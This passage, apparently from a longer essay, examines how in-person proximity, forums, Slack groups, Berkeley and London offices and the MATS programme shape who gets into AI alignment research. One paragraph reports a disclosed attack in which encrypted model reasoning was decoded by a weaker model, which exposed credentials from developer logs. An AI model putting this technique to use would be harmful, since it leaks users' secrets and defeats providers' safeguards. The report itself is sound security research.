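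Campos and colleagues looked for the same benefit at conferences. They reasoned that when the New Orleans meeting was cancelled, co-authors who would both have attended lost a chance to discuss their paper in person, while a co-author going alone did not. The cancellation made no clear difference to whether these papers were published in a journal. The estimated gap between the two groups' publication rates was 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 8 points. Four days together may be too short to improve an existing paper, even if years in the same building help.

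Meeting in person therefore seems to matter most for finding collaborators. Email can then keep a partnership going, though the partnership's best work may suffer. This favours people who already have a circle of colleagues over those who don't yet have one.

### Who gains from travel?

The political science meetings were fairly open by rank, even though conferences cost money and leading researchers get most of the invitations to speak. In the four years of programmes, 36 percent of the association's participants came from institutions outside the world's top 200 in the subject, slightly more than came from the top 50. Across both conferences, the median participant had published nothing in the previous five years in the journals covered. But the association's meeting was much less open by country, since 78 percent of its participants worked in the United States.

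People outside the core also had more to lose when the conference was cancelled. The American Political Science Association (2012) quoted its leaders as calling the cancellation "a particular problem for the untenured members", those without permanent posts. Campos and colleagues found that collaborations were most likely to survive the cancellation if both people worked at large institutions. Researchers at small institutions have fewer colleagues nearby to turn to.

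Cheaper flights have had a similar effect. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration*, a study of chemists with a further test on mathematicians, found that lower travel costs particularly benefited strong scientists with weaker colleagues. After costs fell, chemists also produced more high-quality and novel work, and more projects that combined different skills or relied on specialised equipment. Making it easier to meet thus brought larger gains to the periphery, though these went to good scientists in weak departments and not to everyone outside the core.

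An online conference saves participants the fare, the visa and the nights away from home, so its main benefit should be access for people who cannot travel. It may or may not also lead to contact between participants. In the Harvard experiment, an emailed booklet told everyone who the other participants were and what they wanted to work on, much as an online conference does with a list of participants and recorded talks. People who had shared a room still formed more partnerships. Small live video discussions might work better than a booklet, but the experiment did not include them.

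A rise in attendance from poorer countries would be good evidence of wider access but weak evidence of new collaborations. To find out whether newcomers made contacts, a researcher would have to follow them for several years, as Campos and colleagues did, and check whether they wrote papers with people they had met online. People who choose to attend online may also differ from those who travel, so a fair test would randomly assign some applicants to each kind of meeting.

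### Email after a campus closed

The pandemic stopped nearly all meetings at once. Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Co-location on Human Communication Networks*, studied weak ties in the email network of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before and after the campus closed. Weak ties connect people in distant parts of a network and can bring them news that their close colleagues don't have.

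Over 18 months, the researchers lost more than 4,800 weak ties because they no longer worked in the same place, even though email was as easy to use as before and more necessary. People evidently email acquaintances in other groups partly because they run into them, so losing the chance to meet also reduced their contact online.

MIT News reports that strong ties increased and that each person's contacts changed less from week to week. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had predicted a similar narrowing, but because people would be free to choose among distant partners. At MIT it seems to have happened because people lost contacts that nobody had deliberately chosen.

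The closure also stopped laboratory experiments, left parents looking after children at home, and may have moved conversations from email to video calls or chat. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of weak ties in the email records. To separate them from the effect of distance, Carmody and colleagues looked at researchers whose laboratories were far apart on campus and who would rarely have met by chance anyway. If the pandemic had cut weak ties in general, weak ties between these researchers should have fallen too, but they did not fall significantly.

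This check makes a general pandemic effect less likely, but other explanations remain possible. Neighbouring laboratories may also share equipment or students, and people had less reason to email each other about these while the buildings were closed. The loss of email ties also does not show how much research suffered, since many weak ties may never lead to a paper.

Some of the weak ties came back when MIT reopened part-time. Carmody and colleagues reproduced the main changes with a model in which people form ties based on physical proximity. A hybrid schedule could therefore preserve some chance meetings, but only between people who come in on the same days. Fully remote researchers would miss these meetings, and the loss would be greatest for newcomers, who have few strong ties to rely on.

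## Alignment's public forums

AI alignment researchers publish much of their work where anyone can read it. They post arguments and early results on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on a more selective sister site, the Alignment Forum. They put finished papers on arXiv, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run research blogs. A student anywhere can read a new post the day it appears, so access to published work is about as equal as arXiv made it in physics, though the right to post is less equal.

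| Where | Who can post | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Anyone who registers | Moderators check newcomers' first posts and comments |
| Alignment Forum | Members directly, others through LessWrong | Members and moderators |
| arXiv | Authors who have an endorsement or qualify in another way | Volunteer moderators |
| Laboratory blogs | Mostly the laboratory's own staff | The laboratory |

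### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum officially opened in October 2018 after a trial that began in July, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders wanted a place where leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could learn to contribute.

About 50 to 100 members can post on the AI Alignment Forum without review, according to its page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* They are researchers at organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and their collaborators. The forum's managers wrote that this group "will not grow quickly". The figure may be out of date, because the page still lists the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, among the organisations that support alignment research.

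Non-members of the AI Alignment Forum submit through LessWrong, as *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members of the AI Alignment Forum* explains. Their posts and comments appear on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss them, and also enter a review queue. The Alignment Forum accepts or rejects each submission within three days and gives at least a one-sentence explanation for any rejection. Rejected posts stay on LessWrong.

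Members can also promote anyone's post or comment to the Alignment Forum, so one of the forum's managers compared them to curators in a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The manager said the team "basically never" invites people it does not trust or people without a long record of good work on alignment.

Promotion also depends on which posts the curators see. One person who can promote posts has admitted doing so haphazardly, and could not recall promoting any post they hadn't known about before it was published. If others do the same, an unknown author's post can fail to reach the Alignment Forum without anyone rejecting it. The review queue should prevent this if the reviewers keep up with it.

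The forum is still far more open than the RNA Tie Club was, because its members decide only which posts appear prominently, not who can read them.

### Screening newcomers

The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* introduces newcomers to a culture that is uncommon on web forums. The site's lead moderator wrote it when many more people began to arrive. Moderators review every new user's first contributions, and in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, one of them compares a first post to an admissions essay. The team receives many posts from newcomers and has little time for each, so the moderator advises them to state the post's audience and main point in about three sentences. New users have also faced limits of three comments a day and one post a week. The comment limit loosens as they gain karma, the points they earn when others upvote their writing.

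Some screening is unavoidable on a site that receives many weak posts, but it favours people who already know what a good LessWrong post looks like. An economist with a sound argument could fail the screening by presenting the argument as they would in an economics journal.

Language models have made screening harder, because a fluent post no longer shows that its author spent time on it. LessWrong's first rule on their use required at least one minute of work for every 50 words and forbade the typical style of an AI assistant. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators concede that this amounted to a ban, which they enforced mostly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

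The moderators replaced the rule in 2026. Text now counts as a language model's output if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a model substantially rewrote a person's draft. Authors must put such text in a labelled block, but they can still use a model for research, code or light editing. Software rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled machine writing. The moderators made this test stricter, and it now treats established users much like new ones. They argue that readers take a post as evidence of what its author believes, and that authors cannot properly defend claims a model made for them.

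The new rules are more equal, but a known author can still get a personal answer. Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that he dictates many of his posts and has a model turn the recordings into prose. He thought the new rules would require him to label several popular posts as machine-written. The moderators replied that four posts he had linked to were fine and that their detector had scored them all zero. One moderator offered to consider exemptions for people who wrote in before publishing. A newcomer is less likely to know about this option, and a first post that is mostly labelled blocks will probably not pass moderation.

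It is hard to judge how many good posts the screening keeps out, because the moderators did not report how often their detector mistakes human writing for a model's. In *A Letter to the Editor*, a new member who read the moderators' notes on rejected posts reports being surprised by how many they had turned down as suspected machine writing. That is one person's impression, and many of the rejections may have been right. People who write English as a second language could lose most from the rules, since they have more reason to let a model rewrite whole paragraphs.

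### Votes with different weights

Readers vote posts and comments up or down. On MathOverflow every vote counts the same, but on LessWrong a user's votes gain weight as the user gains karma. LessWrong users can also hold the button down to cast a "strong vote", which counts for more.

Suppose that a newcomer's ordinary vote counts 1 and an established user's strong vote counts 8. These weights are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Two posts each receive ten votes:

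| Post | Votes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 newcomers in favour | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| B | 4 established users strongly in favour, 6 newcomers against | 4 × 8 − 6 × 1 = 26 |

All ten voters liked post A, and most voters disliked post B, yet B's score is more than twice as high.

When a news story brings thousands of new people to the site, this system makes it hard for them to outvote those who know the subject. But it also gives established users more influence over what everyone reads and who gains karma next. If they prefer familiar ideas, the people who share those ideas will gain influence, which is the rich-get-richer pattern that Hesse and colleagues described. A researcher could measure the effect by recalculating old scores with equal weights and checking whether newcomers' posts moved up.

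LessWrong's team also introduced a separate vote for whether readers agree with a comment. The EA Forum adopted the idea, and agreement votes there affect neither the author's karma nor how prominently the comment appears. Readers can therefore disagree with a newcomer's conclusion and still upvote the comment for its argument.

### How outsiders have got in

The Alignment Forum's managers write that many people without personal or professional ties to the main organisations have contributed through LessWrong. They give no figures, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

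Some people joined the Alignment Forum by writing good comments, which a moderator describes in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* as one of the expected routes to membership. A writing day at a summer fellowship for alignment researchers had recently prompted the moderator to look through old applications and approve three or four people. One of them had to ask why they had been approved.

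A doctoral student who worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had more trouble joining the Alignment Forum. In a comment on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, the student describes applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back, even after adding details about the research. Owen, a co-author who was already a member and knew one of the moderators, wrote to them on the student's behalf. The moderator suggested posting on LessWrong and offered to promote the post from there. The student and Owen posted from Owen's account instead, so the student could not answer comments on their own post.

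The student reached the forum's readers but needed a member's help, much as Nirenberg needed Crick's. The forum has since given non-members a formal way to submit work, so a student in the same position today should at least get an answer.

In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, another outsider reports being banned while trying to publish an idea about alignment, and accuses the forums of gatekeeping. The post gives only one side, and the moderators may have had good reasons. These accounts are all testimony, and people who gave up quietly are unlikely to have written one. To find out how open the forums are, a researcher would need to follow everyone who submitted a first post in a given year, including those whose posts the moderators rejected.

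### Theory on the forum, experiments on arXiv

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022), the first large map of the field, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, among other texts. It found that a few authors were very prolific, and that theory appeared mainly on the forum and applied work mainly on arXiv. One of the most prolific authors used the pseudonym "Diffractor", so it was evidently possible to become prominent on the forum without giving a real name or an employer, although colleagues may well have known who Diffractor was.

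Kirchner and colleagues also thought the field's informality made it hard to enter. Researchers shared ideas in many places to save time. Even if everything was free to read, newcomers had to know where to look, and a young researcher could not easily see who was working on what.

Their data are now more than four years old, and the field has grown since. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, mainly to find out whether safety research deals with racism. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of that year's papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4 percent in 2025 (about 1,300).

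Almost none of this growth was in the kind of theory that the Alignment Forum published. Agent foundations, the study of how an ideal goal-directed system would reason, went from about six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, while its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent. Researchers who run experiments on language models can therefore get recognition at conferences without using the forums. The forum's members have much more influence over the careers of people who work on agent foundations, because they have few other places to get recognition.

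### Who connects safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined coauthorship within and between AI safety, which includes alignment, and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination. They selected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and linked authors who had written together. About 83 percent of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

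Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58 percent of these chains. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people.

Most of this concentration, however, is unrelated to the divide. Shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random among the same authors still left the top 1 percent on 52.9 percent of the chains. A few prolific people connect the whole network. The distance between the fields is better evidence of a divide, and it shows a real but moderate separation. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety researchers and ethics researchers could reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

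The 83 percent figure is also partly a product of the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so a joint paper counts towards the labels of both co-authors and makes those labels more likely to match. An author who has written only safety papers cannot have a co-author who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. Of the authors in the network, 51 percent had both safety and ethics keywords.

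The papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety also cover much more than alignment. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 of these papers against a narrower definition, based on the risks that leading AI companies plan for, and only 27 percent met it. Most of the others were about making ordinary machine learning reliable, or about machine learning in general. The co-authorship figures therefore include many people who may never have visited the Alignment Forum.

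The network also omits newcomers, because it includes only authors with at least two papers in the data. This rule excludes nearly four-fifths of authors. The network leaves out arXiv preprints and forum posts as well. Some academic papers cite the forums, but neither study counts how often. Roytburg and Miller themselves cite a 2022 Alignment Forum post on two ways an AI system's goals can go wrong.

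### Shared ideas and unshared models

In their ethnographic study *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. This suggests why the field may stay close-knit even as it grows.

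Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading papers on the forums about how to make the models safer. They say this resembles real careers. If so, the forums let outsiders in, but people enter by adopting the community's ideas. Someone who disagrees with those ideas can read every post and still find few people who want to discuss an alternative. This interpretation is plausible, but we can't tell from a description of the people who joined how many others the community put off.

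Forum users also report a gap in expertise. One moderator wrote that newcomers need not have read the Sequences, LessWrong's founding essays, but benefit from skills not standard in machine learning or in science generally. Academics may see the reverse problem. In a discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts*, one participant doubted that the forums could review technical papers well, because typical commenters did not seem to know enough machine learning to judge the details. If both opinions are right, they would explain why a respected academic might get little useful feedback on the forums and a respected forum author might struggle with peer review.

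Unpublished work may be a larger obstacle than vocabulary. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalist's article in Transformer, describes how researchers worried about human extinction from AI built their own system for exchanging ideas outside universities. Less than a decade ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips. Now companies own the leading models, and some researchers feel that work done without access to them matters less. This account, too, is testimony, and much research needs only the models that companies have released.

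Still, people who work at a laboratory have an advantage. When a company publishes a result on its blog, its own staff may have known about it for months and may also know which experiments failed. They can repeat the work on a model that nobody outside the company can use. An outsider who suspects a mistake can post a criticism on LessWrong the same day, but may have no way to check whether the criticism is right.

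## Alignment's Slack workspaces and Bay Area offices

Alignment researchers also discuss their work privately, often before they post anything, in Slack workspaces, shared drafts and companies' internal systems. Many work in offices that several organisations share. Some of the main offices are in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco.

### Slack, drafts and company channels

Organisers of alignment's Slack workspaces set different conditions for joining and reading the chats. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has an invitation-only workspace for people who take its courses or help to teach them, according to the directory *In-person AI safety communities*. The Alignment Ecosystem Slack asked people who wanted an invitation to outline their involvement in the field. One organiser planned a group for funders and would admit only people who could show that they had directed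 at least $10,000 to alignment.

Once inside a workspace, a newcomer can put a question to the whole group, as on EIES. Private messages are more like the committee email that oceanographers sent to colleagues. A workspace does less for newcomers if no established researchers read it. *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)* invited people who were not yet contributing to alignment to report each week on what they had read, written or applied for. Reporting may keep people motivated, but a group made up only of newcomers cannot introduce them to anyone in the core.

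Researchers also send each other drafts, usually as online documents that colleagues can comment on. The author chooses the readers, much as physicists once chose who would get a printed preprint. But physicists mailed finished papers, whereas comments on a draft can still change its argument. Authors with well-informed friends get their mistakes corrected in private. A newcomer without such friends may first hear about a mistake from strangers on LessWrong.

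Employees get access to a company's internal discussions as part of their job. The closest precedent is a large physics experiment, whose members see results before outsiders do. The comparison no longer holds when a company decides not to publish a result at all.

Some secrecy protects the public, though Crick's club had no such reason for keeping its notes among friends. AI companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning by returning it to users as encrypted text. In an August 2026 paper featured in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Alexander Panfilov and colleagues found that they could pass this text to a weaker model from the same company, which would print it in readable form. From logs that software developers had posted online, they recovered 182 credentials, which may have included passwords. They told the companies about the flaw before publishing it,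 because anyone else who learned of it early could have stolen the same information.

### Shared offices

Constellation, a non-profit research centre, occupies five floors of an office building in downtown Berkeley and hosts over 250 people a week, according to its job advertisements *Site Operations Lead* and *Senior Business Operations Generalist*. It offers ongoing access to "established individuals and organizations in our network", according to its *Programs*, and others can apply for a fellowship or a short visit.

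FAR.AI, a research organisation, runs a smaller office nearby called FAR.Labs. Soon after it opened in March 2023, it had about 30 members, mostly from four organisations. A later job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, puts the number at over 40. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and fees for longer memberships cover the office's running costs.

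Lighthaven, also in Berkeley, is mainly a venue for events and training programmes. It belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports over 35 programmes and large events there in a year, with many thousands of attendees. Mox gives members of partner organisations two free visits a month to its shared office in San Francisco, and people who work on AI safety in other cities can ask to visit.

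| Place | City | How people get in |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | Berkeley | Ongoing access for established people in its network; fellowships and short visits for others |
| FAR.Labs | Berkeley | By application |
| Lighthaven | Berkeley | Mostly by attending a programme or event |
| Mox | San Francisco | Guest visits through a partner organisation, or on request from out of town |

These offices are easier to enter than the RNA Tie Club, which had no application process, but the best terms go to people who already have a reputation. Applicants for Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* should already be working full-time on AI safety or closely related work. The organisers pay for travel, housing and meals for three to six months but provide no stipend, although they may help people who cannot afford to come without one. Fellows cannot take part remotely. They should normally be in the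 office at least three days a week, because the organisers regard working in person with over 100 researchers as one of the main benefits.

Erik Jenner, a former fellow now at Google DeepMind, says in a testimonial that he learned at Constellation about many ideas that later became highly influential. He does not say whether those ideas were already published. If they were unpublished, he had a head start on anyone who relied on the forums; otherwise, the office only pointed him to the right papers.

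Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, says the Constellation office has the highest density of AI safety talent in the world. Since the organisers select people who are already doing well, the success of those people does not show that the office improved their work. The Paris laboratories are better evidence on the effect of proximity because they had little say in where they moved.

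### MATS

The MATS programme is the best-documented route into these offices for people who don't have a reputation yet. Fellows work with a mentor for ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. The programme now runs three cohorts a year, and MATS reports that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. MATS says fellows in the cohort that began on 28 September 2026 receive $5,000 a month, a computing budget, housing and meals. The organisers consider remote participation case by case for exceptional candidates.

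About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and the programme made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, gives these figures and describes three stages of selection: a language model filtered out weak applications, models scored the rest, and mentors then ranked the applicants who had chosen to work with them.

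For experimental research, the score was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The research score, which made up half of the total, was multiplied by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the mentors' work directly, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant who scored 8 out of 10 on everything before this adjustment would get a total of 8 with direct experience, but 0.50 × 4.8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.4 with experience in a distant field.

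This may be a sensible way to predict who will do well in twelve weeks. But it puts people from other fields at a disadvantage, even though MATS says it looks for talent that the usual routes overlook and welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience. The method does have one clear advantage over personal invitations, which is that someone reads a stranger's application. The application takes only one or two hours to fill in.

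MATS says that 75 percent of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In 2025, it counted more than 200 of the about 450 people who had taken part at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. Many alumni therefore have former colleagues inside companies whose internal discussions outsiders cannot read.

It is unclear how many would have got there without MATS, because mentors choose people who already look promising and most applicants want to enter the field anyway. A fairer estimate would compare the last people to get an offer from each mentor with those at the top of the waiting list, who should be almost as good.

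The unsigned analysis also covers a 2025 survey in which alumni said how MATS had helped them. It concludes that connections and a stronger CV mattered more than skills, but in its own table more people named skills (32) than a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) or a reference from their mentor (21). The survey was voluntary, and people with good careers had more reason to answer. The responses suggest that MATS gives people both training and an introduction to the core, but they cannot separate the effects of the two.

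### London

London has become the main alternative to Berkeley in these organisations' own accounts. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Its office has housed small companies such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and several training programmes and independent researchers. As in Berkeley, people and organisations must apply for membership. In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also tried offering shared workspace and networking events in a new London office. That year its alumni went to organisations including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

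With a second centre, people in Britain don't need to get an American visa or move across the Atlantic. It also lets relationships that began in Berkeley continue elsewhere. In 2025, MATS fellows who won a further six to twelve months of funding worked in London by default, and they could keep working with mentors in California, as many BITNET engineers had with former supervisors.

But the two centres share people. LISA named Henry Sleight as one of its advisers when it announced its opening. According to Constellation, he also built up MATS's London programme and now works for Constellation. A London office makes the field less dependent on one city, but it adds less independent judgment if the same people advise and select for both places.

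### The closing of the Lightcone Offices

Lightcone opened an earlier shared office in Berkeley in August 2021. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who helped run it, decided to close it in March 2023. They explained why in the office's Slack on 26 January and later copied their messages into a public post, *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Their reasons show how they thought a shared office affected the field.

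Lightcone's office served people concerned about human extinction, members of the LessWrong community, and effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Habryka and Pace estimated that 500 to 600 people had used it, including guests and partygoers. Over 100 had more or less permanent access. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, and the Lightcone team's time cost about another $75,000 a year. The total was about $1.4 million a year, or at most $14,000 per person with permanent access. The rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be because the team had kept a flexible lease while looking for a permanent site.

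Habryka's main objection was to the community that the office supported. He had assumed that alignment researchers and effective altruists were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping them do more was valuable. He had begun to doubt this before FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded many of their projects, collapsed in November 2022. Afterwards he thought expanding the community was likely enough to be harmful that he could no longer justify the effort.

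He worried in particular that it had sped up the development of AI. In his view, alignment ideas and the people around them had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thought that research on training models with human ratings of their answers had made AI easier to sell and so attracted investment. These concerns are about the whole field, and closing one office would do little to address them. One commenter did not understand how the office itself had made such problems worse.

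Habryka also had objections about the office. He wrote that new offices, more money and more status had made the inner circles of the Bay Area community worse, and that even he worried about being left out. He had given in to strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, which he thought was "probably a terrible mistake".

Pace explained how such pressure had shaped admissions. The team invited people whose work it respected, and also people with good standing in the wider community, such as those with major funding or many readers. Over the final year, standing had dominated his choices, although he doubted that many of the people who had it had done great work. Recognition thus brought access to the office, where people could make contacts that might bring more recognition. This repeated the rich-get-richer pattern, except that the hosts chose who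 got the advantage.

Pace also thought the office had produced few new projects, except among people with a long history together. But the Lightcone Offices may have closed before new partnerships had time to form. They were open for only about nineteen months, and new neighbours in the Paris study took two years or more to start writing more papers together. Pace was also relying on his impressions, not a count of projects.

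He had less trouble finding people who valued the office. He interviewed the leaders of the three organisations based there and thirteen other users, who told him about benefits he had not known of. These conversations made him more hopeful about building something similar in future.

The people in the office did not scatter very far after the closure. FAR, one of the three organisations, opened its own shared office in Berkeley that same month, and Lightcone turned to a new venue, Lighthaven. A later reply to a commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* said that, unlike the old office, Lighthaven mostly charged for its services, had only 10 to 20 permanent residents and brought in more people from other communities. It added that the team still thought places to meet in person were important. The dispute was therefore mostly about whom to support and on what terms, and it provides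 little evidence that sharing an office fails to help research.

### Should researchers move to the Bay Area?

Supporters of shared offices argue that trust takes time. According to Constellation, a permanent workspace lets relationships develop in a way that a conference does not. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the company almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Founders need to know and trust each other, he says, and at MATS they could watch each other's research without committing to anything. His company is in London, so his example supports spending time in a shared office, but not necessarily moving there permanently.

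Being there can also save time. Dan Valentine, now at Anthropic, recalls that his MATS mentor got him access to more models and a larger computing budget, and introduced him to future collaborators. A researcher elsewhere could in principle get all of this by email but would need to know whom to ask. Both men's accounts come from MATS's website, where people who gained nothing from the programme are unlikely to appear.

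A third argument is that people criticise each other more frankly in private. Habryka first set out his doubts about Anthropic and other organisations in messages that outsiders could not read. But he was willing to publish them a few weeks later, so privacy helped him with a first draft but was not essential. He also describes private messages that worked against frank criticism, in which several influential people asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors with moderation. None of them had first argued against the posts in public.

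Habryka is also the clearest critic of living close together. Many people in alignment had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley and had better ideas once they got away from the community. He did not know whether their work had improved. If they were right, the reason may be that people who eat lunch together every day come to share assumptions, as Robert Solow was drawn towards Samuelson's kind of economics. That could be a serious problem for a field trying to notice mistakes in its own plans. Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI has the opposite impression of Constellation, where he says every lunch leads to rich discussions about the future of AI. Both could be right, since people who share assumptions can still have rich discussions.

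Moving is also expensive, and many foreigners need a visa. Constellation covers travel and housing for visiting fellows and helps them with visas, but someone who is refused a visa cannot take part remotely. People with children or a partner who works may also be unable to leave for several months. The programmes cover much of the cost for the people they select, but others have to pay Bay Area rents themselves or stay away.

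Dependence on a few hosts and funders is a further risk. When Lightcone closed its offices, three organisations had about two months to find somewhere else. Lightcone also runs LessWrong, so a shortage of money there would threaten both a main venue and the main public forum. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave FAR.AI $12 million to fund other researchers. FAR.AI considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate everyone, though it plans to open some grants to public applications. LessWrong's moderators face the same problem with newcomers' posts, and a recommendation from someone in the core counts for more when nobody has time to judge a stranger's work.

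The organisations count visitors, papers and jobs. Those figures do not measure how much earlier insiders learn of a result, who gets comments on a draft, or whether a good researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo falls behind without early news or comments. The earlier cases can only suggest answers. Alignment's shared offices and training programmes mostly date from 2021 or later, so it is too early to see their effect on whole careers. The studies of BITNET and Paris relied on records of papers and co-authors, which would miss any result that a company never publishes.
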